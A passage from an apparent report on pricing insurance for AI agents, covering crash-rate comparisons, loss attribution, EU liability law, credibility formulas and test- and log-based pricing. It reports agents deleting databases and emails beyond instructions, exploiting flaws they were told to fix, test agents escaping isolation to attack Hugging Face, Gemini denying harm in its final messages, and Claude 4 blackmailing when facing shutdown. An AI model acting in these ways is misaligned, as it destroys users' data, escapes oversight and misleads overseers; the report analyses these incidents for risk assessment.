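| Injury claims, 2024 update | 25.3 million | 0.08 | About 1.0 |
| Injury crashes, Waymo (2026) | 271 million | About 0.7 | About 3.8 |
| Crashes, IIHS (2026) | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 |
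| Crashes reported to the regulator, Jang | 116 million | 5.59 | – |

Waymo's rate in the last row is about 13 times its combined rate of property and injury claims in the 2024 update. The periods and cities differ, but most of the gap probably comes from counting crash reports instead of liability claims, since many reported crashes are minor or someone else's fault. Even with a reliable count of miles, an insurer that treated crash reports as liability claims would charge far too much.

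Critics have mostly questioned how far the crash comparisons apply. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to Waymo's lower crash rate. NAMIC, a US association of mutual insurers, says insurers still need credible data on frequency, severity, cause and repair costs before they can charge differently for automated miles (reported in Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

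### Why a mile ages better than a task

Some miles are riskier than others. Jang found 2.90 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.15 in Austin. Some of that difference could come from error in the mileage figures, because the regulator's file contains no mileage and Jang had to estimate each city's from milestones Waymo had published. Insurers can charge different rates in different cities to reflect real differences in risk, as they do for human drivers. Last year's miles are a reasonable guide to next year's because streets, speed limits and traffic change slowly.

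A software update can quickly change how a self-driving car drives, so Jang treats each new version of Waymo's software as one that may change the risk abruptly. Insurers of agents face the same problem when a developer releases a new model. Car insurers, though, can still measure driving in miles after an update, so they can compare claims per mile before and after it to see whether the new version is safer.

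The value of the tasks agents do can change over time. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 used freelance job postings to estimate the value of the typical task, which rose by an average of about 25% over the seven months. If losses rose in line with value, an insurer that charged a fixed price per task and expected to spend 65% of it on claims would have been spending 81% by the end. Losses may not follow value that closely, since a more valuable task isn't necessarily more dangerous. Still, an insurer that saw claims per task rise by a quarter couldn't easily tell whether agents had become less reliable or customers had given them bigger jobs.

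Time is also an unstable measure of agent work. The Anthropic study found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. An average would have hidden the change in the longest stretches, where people were probably giving the agent its most ambitious work. Anthropic also released a setting that makes one model produce output 2.5 times faster, so an hour of agent work can now contain much more activity.

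Agents' error rates also have no human baseline. Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers over billions of miles, but nobody has a similar record of how many times per thousand attempts employees delete the wrong table or pay the wrong supplier. So an insurer can't start from the human rate and adjust it for agents.

Insurers can come closest to a unit of work as stable as the mile in car insurance by covering agents with one narrow job. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $200 and do nothing else, the insurer can count refunds and check the total against the deployer's bank records. A $200 refund next year will expose the deployer to the same loss as one today, whichever model issues it. A general assistant has no such unit, because its owner can give it access to other systems, such as payroll, at any time.

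## Establishing what caused a loss and who pays

Even an agent that can only issue refunds of up to $200 can cause a loss that is hard to classify. Suppose a software vendor renames a field in the deployer's order system, and the agent reads every order as returned and sends out 5,000 unearned refunds of $200 each before anyone notices. The deployer loses $1 million. The renamed field caused the loss, because the agent would not have sent the refunds otherwise. The vendor may be legally responsible, but if its contract caps its liability at twelve months of fees and the deployer pays $2,000 a month, it owes at most $24,000. The deployer's cyber insurer may owe nothing, because nobody broke into the system.

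The factual cause of a loss is what made it happen, and the usual test is whether the loss would have happened without it. Legal responsibility is a duty to compensate someone under a statute, a contract or a court's judgment. The policy trigger is the event that must occur before the insurer pays. One loss can have several factual causes. In this example, a daily cap on refunds would also have prevented most of the damage, but the deployer never set one.

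### Why the price depends on all three

Suppose two insurers each cover 10,000 similar firms for a year. For each insurer, 100 firms lose data, 40 because of an attack and 60 because of an AI agent that nobody had attacked. Insurer A's policy pays only after an attack, so A records 40 claims, a frequency of 0.4%. Insurer B's policy pays in both cases, so B records 100 claims, or 1%. If the two pool their claims data without recording causes, B's customers look two and a half times as risky as A's, and the combined frequency of 0.7% is too high for A's policy and too low for B's. If B records the cause of each loss, A can pick out the 40 that its policy would have covered.

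Legal responsibility affects the insurer's net cost, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually use its customer's legal rights to recover money from whoever was at fault. It normally has no greater rights than the customer had, so an insurer that paid for the refunds would recover at most $24,000 from the vendor.

Pooling loss data works only if insurers classify the same event in the same way. Press reports on the Kiro outage blamed Amazon's agent for deciding to delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites both versions. Both could be true, since an agent with less access could not have done the damage. One insurer might therefore file the loss under agent error and another under access control.

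When a report names several causes, Wang and Alam's team choose the one closest to the agent's decision. That makes counts more consistent, but an insurer setting discounts should record every cause it can establish. Tighter limits on access might have prevented the Kiro outage, whichever account of its cause is right.

### The evidence an investigator needs

According to Li, agents are hard to underwrite mainly because they leave a thin audit trail and can behave differently when given the same task twice. The table lists the main evidence an investigator would want.

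| Evidence | What it can help establish | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls and their results | Which command did the damage, and what the agent had read before it | A web page that misled the agent may have changed since |
| Model and version | Whether the deployer still runs the model that failed | The provider may have withdrawn that model |
| Permissions and credentials | Whether narrower access would have prevented the loss | The deployer may have changed the settings afterwards |
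| Prompts and earlier conversation | What people had told the agent to do | The agent may no longer have had an early instruction in its working memory |
| Human approvals | Whether someone agreed to the action | The person may not have understood what they were approving |

To establish why an agent caused a loss, an investigator would need to know what text the model was working from when it acted, as well as what the user had typed. Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent only to suggest which emails to delete. The agent then condensed its record of the conversation to save space, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. A log of everything Yue typed would make it look as if the agent still had the instruction and didn't follow it.

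Trout and colleagues want insurers to require such logs before they issue a policy. Without the logs, the insurer's claims adjuster has little evidence beyond the customer's own account. Trout and colleagues also want investigators to examine the deployer's decisions, such as whether it ignored warnings from tests. Few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, but investigators will need the data for those that are. Even when there is an investigation, lawyers may keep the findings privileged.

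The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. In tests by Wang and Alam's team, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

Rerunning the task is better, but a rerun without harm doesn't rule out the agent as the cause. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a different command later. In one of the team's tests, a model caused harm in 12 of 30 repeats. At that rate, three reruns would all be harmless about 22% of the time (0.6³), so an adjuster who ran only three could easily blame the wrong thing.

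### Rebuilding incidents without the blamed cause

Wang and Alam's team at Texas A&M University used a method called ROGUE-AI to test whether the causes named in public reports could produce the harm. They published the results in November 2026. AI agents do most of the work, including finding reports and building the tests, while ordinary code determines whether harm occurred.

The agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked each record against the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. About 30% of the original records therefore contained an error that an actuary could have copied.

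The team kept 199 verified incidents in which an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. It sorted them by setting and cause, then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents, including at least one of each type. Each replication was meant to have a matched control, a copy of the same situation without the hazard blamed in the incident report, but two ended up without one.

In the replication of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function during a freeze on changes. The project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

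The team measures the effect of a hazard on a given model as

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" matters because firms that test on live databases may be careless in other ways too. If an insurer simply compared their claims with other firms' claims, it could blame the shared database for losses that had other causes. Here the experimenter changes the database and leaves everything else alone.

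OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The estimated average effect across all replications is 17.7 percentage points. Across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the harm rate was 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it.

The study says it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but it counts any replication in which a model caused harm even once. With the five main models, only 32 replications passed the team's statistical test. Another 23 produced harm too rarely to pass, two had no control but also produced harm, and 51 produced none. The team then retried those 51 with older or weaker models, more time for the agents or missing product details restored, and 39 of them produced harm. The 89% is good evidence that most of the reported failures are possible, but weaker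 evidence that the reports identified the right cause.

The situation affected harm rates much more than the model did. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation, and differences between the five models explained 2%. If real deployments are similar, an insurer will learn more from what an agent can access than from which of these models it runs.

The study also gives insurers reason to be cautious about relying on questionnaires. In the replications where each model failed most often, the team repeated the user's rule, such as a ban on changes, in the task itself. The models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. When a simulated user was asked to confirm risky actions, no model caused harm in its 27 sessions, but this safeguard also stopped useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard.

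### What the replications leave open

The researchers had no access to the companies' logs, so they can show that a shared database is enough to cause a deletion like Replit's, but not that it caused the original one. Most reports also omit the model's version, so they used current models. When they ran the Replit test on two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three attempts each.

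Some old failures may no longer be relevant to prices. In February 2026, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger far more tokens than intended. A team that tried to reproduce the mistake valued the transfer at $441,000, while one news headline put it at $250,000. None of the team's five main models repeated the mistake, but a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did.

The team put a hazard in each of those sessions, so the 18% to 33% range is not a claims frequency. Nobody knows how common these hazards are in real deployments, but if one task in 1,000 contained one and agents failed a quarter of the time, harm would occur in one task in 4,000.

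Public reporting also affected which incidents the team could study. Of the 72 incidents with real harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker, compared with 34 of 81 harmful generative AI cases (42%) in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Some of the gap must come from definitions. ROGUE-AI left out agents working for malicious owners and counted ten attack campaigns separately, while the registry includes malware campaigns. When a third AI model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, its labels differed from the originals in six cases on whether there was an attacker. An insurer can't use either collection to determine what share of losses involve no attacker.

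### Contracts and the law

No country treats AI agents as legal persons, so the law attributes what they do to the people or companies behind them. Li considers this principle settled, but it doesn't always identify which company has to pay. In 2024, a US court allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. Under the court's reasoning, both Workday and an employer using its software could be directly liable.

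Between businesses, the contract often determines who pays. Some providers go further than capping their liability and leave the customer with the whole loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Such a disclaimer moves the loss from the provider's insurer to the customer's, or to the customer alone, without changing what caused it.

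The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), limits such disclaimers, but only for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers may well dispute whether giving an existing agent a new model makes it a new product.

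Only people can claim under the new directive, not companies. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

A business whose agent deletes its customer database therefore has no claim under the directive. Someone whose agent sends their savings to the wrong account can't claim for the lost money alone either, although they could claim for wages lost after an injury. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It would not cover most of the deletions and wrong payments that agents have caused so far.

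The directive makes claims easier to prove for the harm it does cover. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a plausible claim is enough for a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

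The court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but doing so will be hard if it kept no logs.

Because of these presumptions, a court could order a company to pay without anyone finding out why its agent failed. The judgment would establish legal responsibility, but it would not give an actuary proof that a defect caused the loss.

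A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm supplied the model. The model's provider may also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce their liability, although it could determine whether a cyber policy pays.

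Some of these claims are likely to arrive late. The injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. The European Commission will publish a database of judgments, but only final ones from appeal courts and the highest courts. It will probably take years to include enough agent cases to be useful to an actuary.

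National law and contracts will continue to govern businesses' own losses. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

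### Losses without a hacker

Carrier Management gives an example of an agent causing a loss without the security event that most cyber policies require. A company asks an agent to fix security flaws in its network. The agent instead exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The result looks like a data breach, but there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

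Insurers disagree about how to treat such cases. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. But if an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision, some insurers may classify the loss as a non-cyber event.

The same event can also lead to different kinds of claim under two companies' policies. In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests with tens of thousands of agents in environments that were meant to be isolated. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person directed. Hugging Face found that an outside system had reached its credentials and moved through several internal clusters, which looks like an ordinary intrusion. Its insurer might still ask whether an AI agent fits the policy's definition of an attacker. OpenAI had no intruder, so any claim on its own insurance would more likely concern its liability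 to Hugging Face. Anyone pooling the two companies' claims would need to recognise that they came from one event, even though different policy terms triggered them.

Some exclusions depend on a cause that is hard to establish. An insurer might want to exclude errors that originate in the underlying model, because one faulty model could affect many customers. Trout and colleagues explain that to apply this exclusion, the adjuster would have to work out whether the error more likely came from the model or from the deployer's own engineering. That could involve running the same prompts on the model alone and checking the deployer's instructions and data. If the deployer hasn't kept them, the exclusion is practically unenforceable.

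### Three hard cases

A headline in 2026 reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error, and ROGUE-AI lists the story as one of two reports that contradicted their sources. An actuary should remove the incident from any count of agent failures. The production still lost its work, and an insurer might pay under a policy that covers accidental deletion by anyone. If the insurer had coded the claim when the headline appeared, it would need to correct the cause in its file, without changing the payment, to keep the error out of its data.

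Other losses occur because a person believes what an agent tells them. In 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor reportedly invented a login rule, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Both the false statement and the customers' decisions were factual causes. Cursor's maker lost revenue, but most insurance policies would probably have covered little of it, because there was no outage, intruder or lawsuit. Air Canada's chatbot also invented a rule, but the airline owed a customer money as a result, which is much closer to what professional liability insurance covers.

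Human approval makes it harder to establish what caused a loss. Suppose an agent wrongly marks an invoice as genuine and an employee approves the payment. Both the agent's mistake and the employee's approval were necessary for the loss, so a record that allows only one cause will be misleading. If an insurer attributed every loss from an approved action to the employee who approved it, the most closely supervised agents would appear to cause almost no losses.

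The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is an even harder case, because the attackers used Binance's own AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the exchange's wallets.

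In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps, including the fake recruiter and the stolen credentials, did not require an AI model. Segal's company sells protection against suspicious activity on video calls, so he has reason to emphasise the fake interviews, but the published sequence of events supports his account.

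The attackers caused the theft, but it is unclear whether they needed the AI tool. To find out, an investigator would have to know what the tool did and whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without it. ROGUE-AI makes this comparison with its controls, but nobody outside Binance has the records to attempt it here. Evidence may also be slow to emerge after attacks like this because, as Segal points out, an employee who falls for a fake interview has to admit to job-hunting to report it.

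Legally, the thieves are responsible, but Binance is unlikely to collect from them. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance has promised to cover all customer losses, whether or not a court would have ordered it to. A liability insurer might not reimburse those payments, because many liability policies don't cover payments that the policyholder makes voluntarily.

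An intrusion with stolen credentials would normally count as a security event, so an insurer would have trouble denying the claim on the grounds that there was no hacker. It might instead cite an AI exclusion, if the policy had one as broad as W.R. Berkley's. The outcome could then depend on how much the AI tool contributed to the theft.

The coding decision would greatly affect a small dataset. If an actuary added the Binance theft to ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents with real harm and assumed the others cost nothing, the average loss would be about $86 million. Recoveries could reduce this, since about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. For now, an insurer should record the theft as an attack in which an AI tool played an unknown part, and exclude it from the losses it uses to price agents' own mistakes.

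## How many claims are enough, and what can stand in for them

Without the Binance theft, an insurer would have a more typical set of agent losses, but too few for a reliable average. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, a textbook chapter, traces the study of this problem to Mowbray's 1914 paper "How extensive a payroll exposure is necessary to give a dependable pure premium?" In 1918 Whitney proposed a compromise for groups with too few claims of their own, which was to average their claims with those of all groups.

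The weight an actuary gives to a group's own claims is its credibility, Z, which runs from 0 to 1. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, goes to other information:

estimate = Z × (own claims) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of carpenters whose recent claims suggest a rate of $5 per $100 of payroll when the current rate is $10. If the recent claims had a weight (Z) of 0.25, the new rate would be $8.75.

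### The 1,082-claim standard

The classical method first sets the number of claims needed for full weight, or Z = 1. A common choice is enough claims for the observed frequency to fall within 5% of its true value 90% of the time.

Suppose an insurer should expect n claims. If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √n. With 100 expected claims, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the total. With 10,000 it is 100, or only 1%. When n is fairly large, about 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number, so the insurer needs

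1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

At the 0.02 claims per firm-year in this report's first worked example, 1,082 claims would take about 54,000 firm-years.

That covers only frequency. The pure premium also depends on the size of claims. Actuaries measure how much claim sizes vary with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is their standard deviation divided by their average. If 99 of every 100 claims cost $37,000 and the other costs $3.8 million, the average is about $75,000 and the CV is about 5.

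*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from an open actuarial textbook, derives the standard for the pure premium. With n expected claims, the standard deviation of total losses, as a share of the expected total, is √((1 + CV²) ÷ n). The 1 reflects chance variation in the number of claims, and the CV² reflects variation in their size. The insurer therefore needs 1,082 × (1 + CV²) claims, or about 28,000 if the CV is 5.

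| Accuracy, 90% of the time | Claims needed for frequency | Claims needed for the pure premium, if the CV is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | 1,082 | About 28,100 |
| Within 10% | 271 | About 7,000 |
| Within 20% | 68 | About 1,800 |
| Within 30% | 30 | About 780 |

Mahler and Dean accept that choosing 5% and 90% is a matter of judgment, and an insurer with a new product might accept a looser standard. But if it underestimated its losses by 30%, it would spend 93% of its premiums on claims instead of the 65% it had planned.

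The 28,000 figure is approximate, because the normal curve fits poorly when a few huge claims dominate the total. Some severity distributions have no finite CV, and for those no number of claims meets the standard.

A limit on each payment greatly reduces the number of claims needed. If the insurer in the example pays at most $1 million per claim, the CV falls to about 2 and the standard to about 5,650 claims. Low limits therefore protect a new insurer from large losses and help it find the right price sooner.

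Claims that arrive together increase the number of claims an insurer needs. If a faulty model update always produced claims in batches of ten, the insurer would need 10,820 claims to estimate frequency, because each batch would be only one independent event.

An insurer with fewer claims than the standard gives them partial weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of its claims to the standard. The 40 claims in the first worked example would get a weight of √(40 ÷ 1,082), or 19%, for frequency, and less than 4% for the pure premium if the CV were 5. If that insurer's own claims implied a pure premium of $1,500 and other information implied $3,000, it would settle on about $2,943, so its two years of claims would have lowered the figure by $57.

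### When a few claims deserve more weight

The square-root rule can give too little weight to good evidence. It would give Waymo's nine property damage claims a weight of only 9%, although the claim rate for human drivers implied about 76 claims over the same distance. The rule limits random swings in the price, but it doesn't account for how wrong the information that gets the rest of the weight might be.

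In 1967 Hans Bühlmann published a formula that takes this into account:

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience, measured in units such as firm-years, and k is the average random variation within a group divided by the variation in true risk between groups. Mahler and Dean explain that this approach minimises the squared error of the estimate.

Suppose an insurer groups its customers by type of agent, and the average frequency is 0.02 claims per firm-year. The random variance of one firm-year is then also about 0.02. If the true frequencies of the different types have a standard deviation of 0.01, their variance is 0.0001 and k is 200. A type with 2,000 firm-years gets a weight of 2,000 ÷ 2,200, or 91%. If the types are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.002, k is 5,000 and the weight falls to 29%.

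Forty claims can therefore receive 91% of the weight when the average of other agents is a poor guide to this one. For the pure premium, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a CV of 5, k rises to 5,200 and the weight drops to 28%.

To calculate k, an insurer has to know how much the underlying risk differs between types of agent. It would normally learn this from the claims of many types, so until those claims exist, it can only guess at k.

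### If old claims go out of date

Both formulas, as used so far, give a claim from three years ago the same weight as one from last month. Suppose claims on AI agents lose half their weight every four months. This month's claims would then count in full, last month's at 84.1%, and those from the month before at 70.7%.

With r as the monthly factor of 0.841 and m new claims a month, the weighted record estimates frequency as precisely as this many claims of equal weight:

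m × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) ≈ 11.6 × m

The effective number of claims is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. To match the precision of 1,082 claims, the insurer needs about 94 new claims a month indefinitely, because the old ones keep losing weight. At 0.02 claims per firm-year, it would have to insure about 56,000 firms at all times. For the pure premium with a CV of 5, it would need about 2,400 claims a month.

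The four-month figure is illustrative and comes from the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete alone. Trout and colleagues add that new uses, safeguards and vulnerabilities emerge at a similar pace. That makes four months plausible, but task length measures what agents can do, and nobody has measured how quickly old claims involving agents lose their relevance. If claims took a year to lose half their weight, 31 a month would be enough, and if they took three years, about 10 a month would be.

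Some evidence suggests that claims lose relevance more slowly. In the ROGUE-AI replications, the situation affected harm far more than the choice of model did. Claims from firms that test code on live databases might therefore stay relevant after the firms change models. But all five models were current, so the result is weak evidence of how next year's models will behave.

Insurers could also cover agents whose risk changes slowly, such as those that can only issue small refunds. Some defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads should also keep working when the model changes. Trout and colleagues contrast CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data separate by design, with filters that try to recognise attacks and may miss new ones. Claims from agents protected by designs like CaMeL should stay useful for pricing for longer.

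An estimate based on recent claims can be precise but still out of date. Suppose agent losses per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years, as AIUC's incident ratio did from 2023 to 2025. Even if the weight given to each claim halved every four months, the weighted average would overstate the current frequency by about 60%. An actuary could correct for a steady decline like this, but not for a sudden change when a new model arrives.

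Cyber insurers already have trouble predicting losses from past incidents. A panel reported by techUK (2026), a British technology trade association, concluded that even 15 to 20 years of incident data have limited predictive value because threats change so quickly.

### Losses from people and software

With so few agent claims, pricing depends almost entirely on other information. The easiest source is existing insurance. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve, reports that technology companies can buy standard errors and omissions cover with an AI endorsement from insurers such as Hiscox and Hartford. These insurers base the price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software, without assessing the AI. For these customers, the other information is therefore the past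 losses of ordinary software firms.

Data on losses caused by conventional software and employees can stand in for agent claims better for severity than for frequency, because many losses cost much the same whether a person or an agent causes them. Trout and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that frequencies carry over. Conventional software usually does the same thing each time and has a limited purpose, while agents accept open-ended instructions. Employees can be deceived, for example by a scam email, but they don't all change at once, as agents running on the same model can when it is updated.

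Severity can differ too if an agent repeats a mistake faster than a person could. An employee who misreads the refund policy might issue 20 wrong refunds before a colleague notices. In the earlier example, the agent issued 5,000. The insurer could use data on human errors to estimate the loss from each wrong refund, but not how many an agent would issue.

### Using test results as failure rates

An insurer can also test the agent. How well this works depends on what the policy covers.

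Munich Re has sold AI performance guarantees under the name aiSure since 2018. According to Proeve, the policy pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold or the model produces discriminatory outputs. With an accuracy guarantee, the insured event is a test result. Suppose a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy on an annual check of 1,000 cases, and earlier tests put the model's true accuracy at 96%. The measured accuracy would fall below 95% by chance about 5% of the time, and the insurer can calculate this without past claims. The insurer still has to judge how likely the model or its data is to change during the year.

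AIUC covers the harm an agent causes, which is further from anything a test can measure. The probability in Trout and colleagues' formula would come from performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's normal work and count its failures. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave, helps set the upper end of severity. For example, testers might find the most sensitive data they can get the agent to leak. Trout and colleagues call the resulting scores "quasi-actuarial data".

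Tests have three advantages over claims. They apply to one particular agent, an insurer can repeat them as soon as the developer changes the model, and they can include a large number of tasks. If an agent completes 300,000 independent test tasks without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks of that kind.

Real work may not consist of tasks of that kind, however, and not every failure leads to a claim. Suppose, as before, that one task in 1,000 contains a hazard and the agent fails on a quarter of those. Half of the failures do damage before anyone stops them, and a fifth of those cost more than the deductible. The insurer would then get one claim per 40,000 tasks. Testing the agent on hazardous tasks measures only how often it fails on them. If each of the other three figures could be half or double what is assumed here, the true rate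 could be anywhere from one claim in 5,000 tasks to one in 320,000, and better tests of the agent would not narrow that range.

Failure counts also treat cheap and expensive errors alike. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas, 2021) studies classifiers that sort cases into two groups, and recommends setting them according to the worst losses instead of accuracy when some errors cost much more than others. Suppose a fraud filter misses 10 false invoices at $50,000 each and blocks 500 honest ones at $100 each. Its 510 errors cost $550,000. A stricter setting that misses 4 and blocks 1,500 makes almost three times as many errors but costs only $350,000. An insurer can put a price on both kinds of error such a classifier can make, but an agent with many tools can fail in far more ways.

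Proeve adds that a model's rate of invented answers changes with the test set, the evaluator and the business setting. He also objects that the evidence isn't independent when the insurer runs the tests, as Armilla and AIUC do. This is a fair concern, although the insurer has a reason to test accurately because it pays the claims. Proeve also quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

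### Expert scenarios and the nuclear precedent

Experts can also estimate losses that have not happened yet. An insurer might ask them how likely an agent is to wipe a firm's database and its backups, and what that would cost. If they estimate a 1 in 200 chance each year and a $400,000 loss, the scenario adds $2,000 to the pure premium. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 1,000, the added amount ranges from $4,000 to $400.

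Scenarios are most useful for losses outside past experience. According to a 2026 climate essay from the Society of Actuaries, credibility methods interpolate from the past, while catastrophe models use engineering and physics to simulate events that have never happened. A storm model can calculate wind speeds from the laws of atmospheric motion. Nobody has comparable laws for what an agent will do with an ambiguous instruction, so scenarios about agents depend much more on expert judgment.

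Laboratory findings can suggest loss scenarios. Zhu cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a contrived situation where it faced shutdown. He treats such evaluations as evidence about how losses might arise, not as actuarial loss experience.

Commercial nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues say insurers were pricing its risks remarkably accurately by the 1970s, despite extremely limited data. Insurers had engineers inspect the plants, and differences in the engineers' safety reports could change a premium by up to about 40%. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a body to accredit operators, inspect one another's plants and pool incident data. Serious incidents then declined sharply, and nuclear insurers kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

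This is good evidence that insurers can sell cover before they have many claims, but weaker evidence that their prices were right. If a period contains one serious accident, the true expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 4.7, a range of more than 90 to 1. Very different prices would therefore be consistent with that record.

Reactors also change slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents. An engineer's report on a reactor could stay useful for years, while a report on an agent might describe a model the deployer has already replaced. But an insurer can make an agent fail thousands of times in a test environment, which nobody could do with a reactor.

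### Pricing from an agent's logs

The most detailed method for pricing agents without claims is the one Xu and colleagues base on agents' logs, which they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of one task, and the method combines it with facts about the customer to estimate the insurer's expected payment:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- p is the probability of a claim.
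- v, from 0 to 1, is how clearly the records would attribute the loss to the agent.
- ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps.
- S is the cost of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit.
- E means the average over possible values of S.

A policy with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit would cover $275,000 of a $300,000 loss. If p is 1%, v is 0.8 and ρ is 10%, the expected payment is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $275,000, or $1,980. A drawback of the formula is that an agent looks cheaper to insure when its losses are hard to trace, because a low v reduces the expected payment.

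To estimate p, the method scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened and how clearly it would explain a loss. In one example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then makes a bulk change to a live database. The six steps that only read files score zero, and the database change scores 0.621 out of 1. The whole session scores 0.290, which a formula converts into a 22.1% chance of failure.

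With $29,200 at stake and a 22.1% chance of failure, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding a charge for the worst outcomes and a small margin brings the premium to $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Hardly any customer would pay that for one task, especially since Xu and colleagues assume that a coding company can have a person review the work for $80. The 22.1% comes from a formula with default settings, not from observed failures.

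In Xu and colleagues' simulation of 25,000 tasks, a flat price per product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the logs differed by $569. These results are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be in practice. The simulation assigned each task a true probability of failure and generated the log from that probability with some random noise, so the logs already contained most of the information needed to estimate the expected loss.

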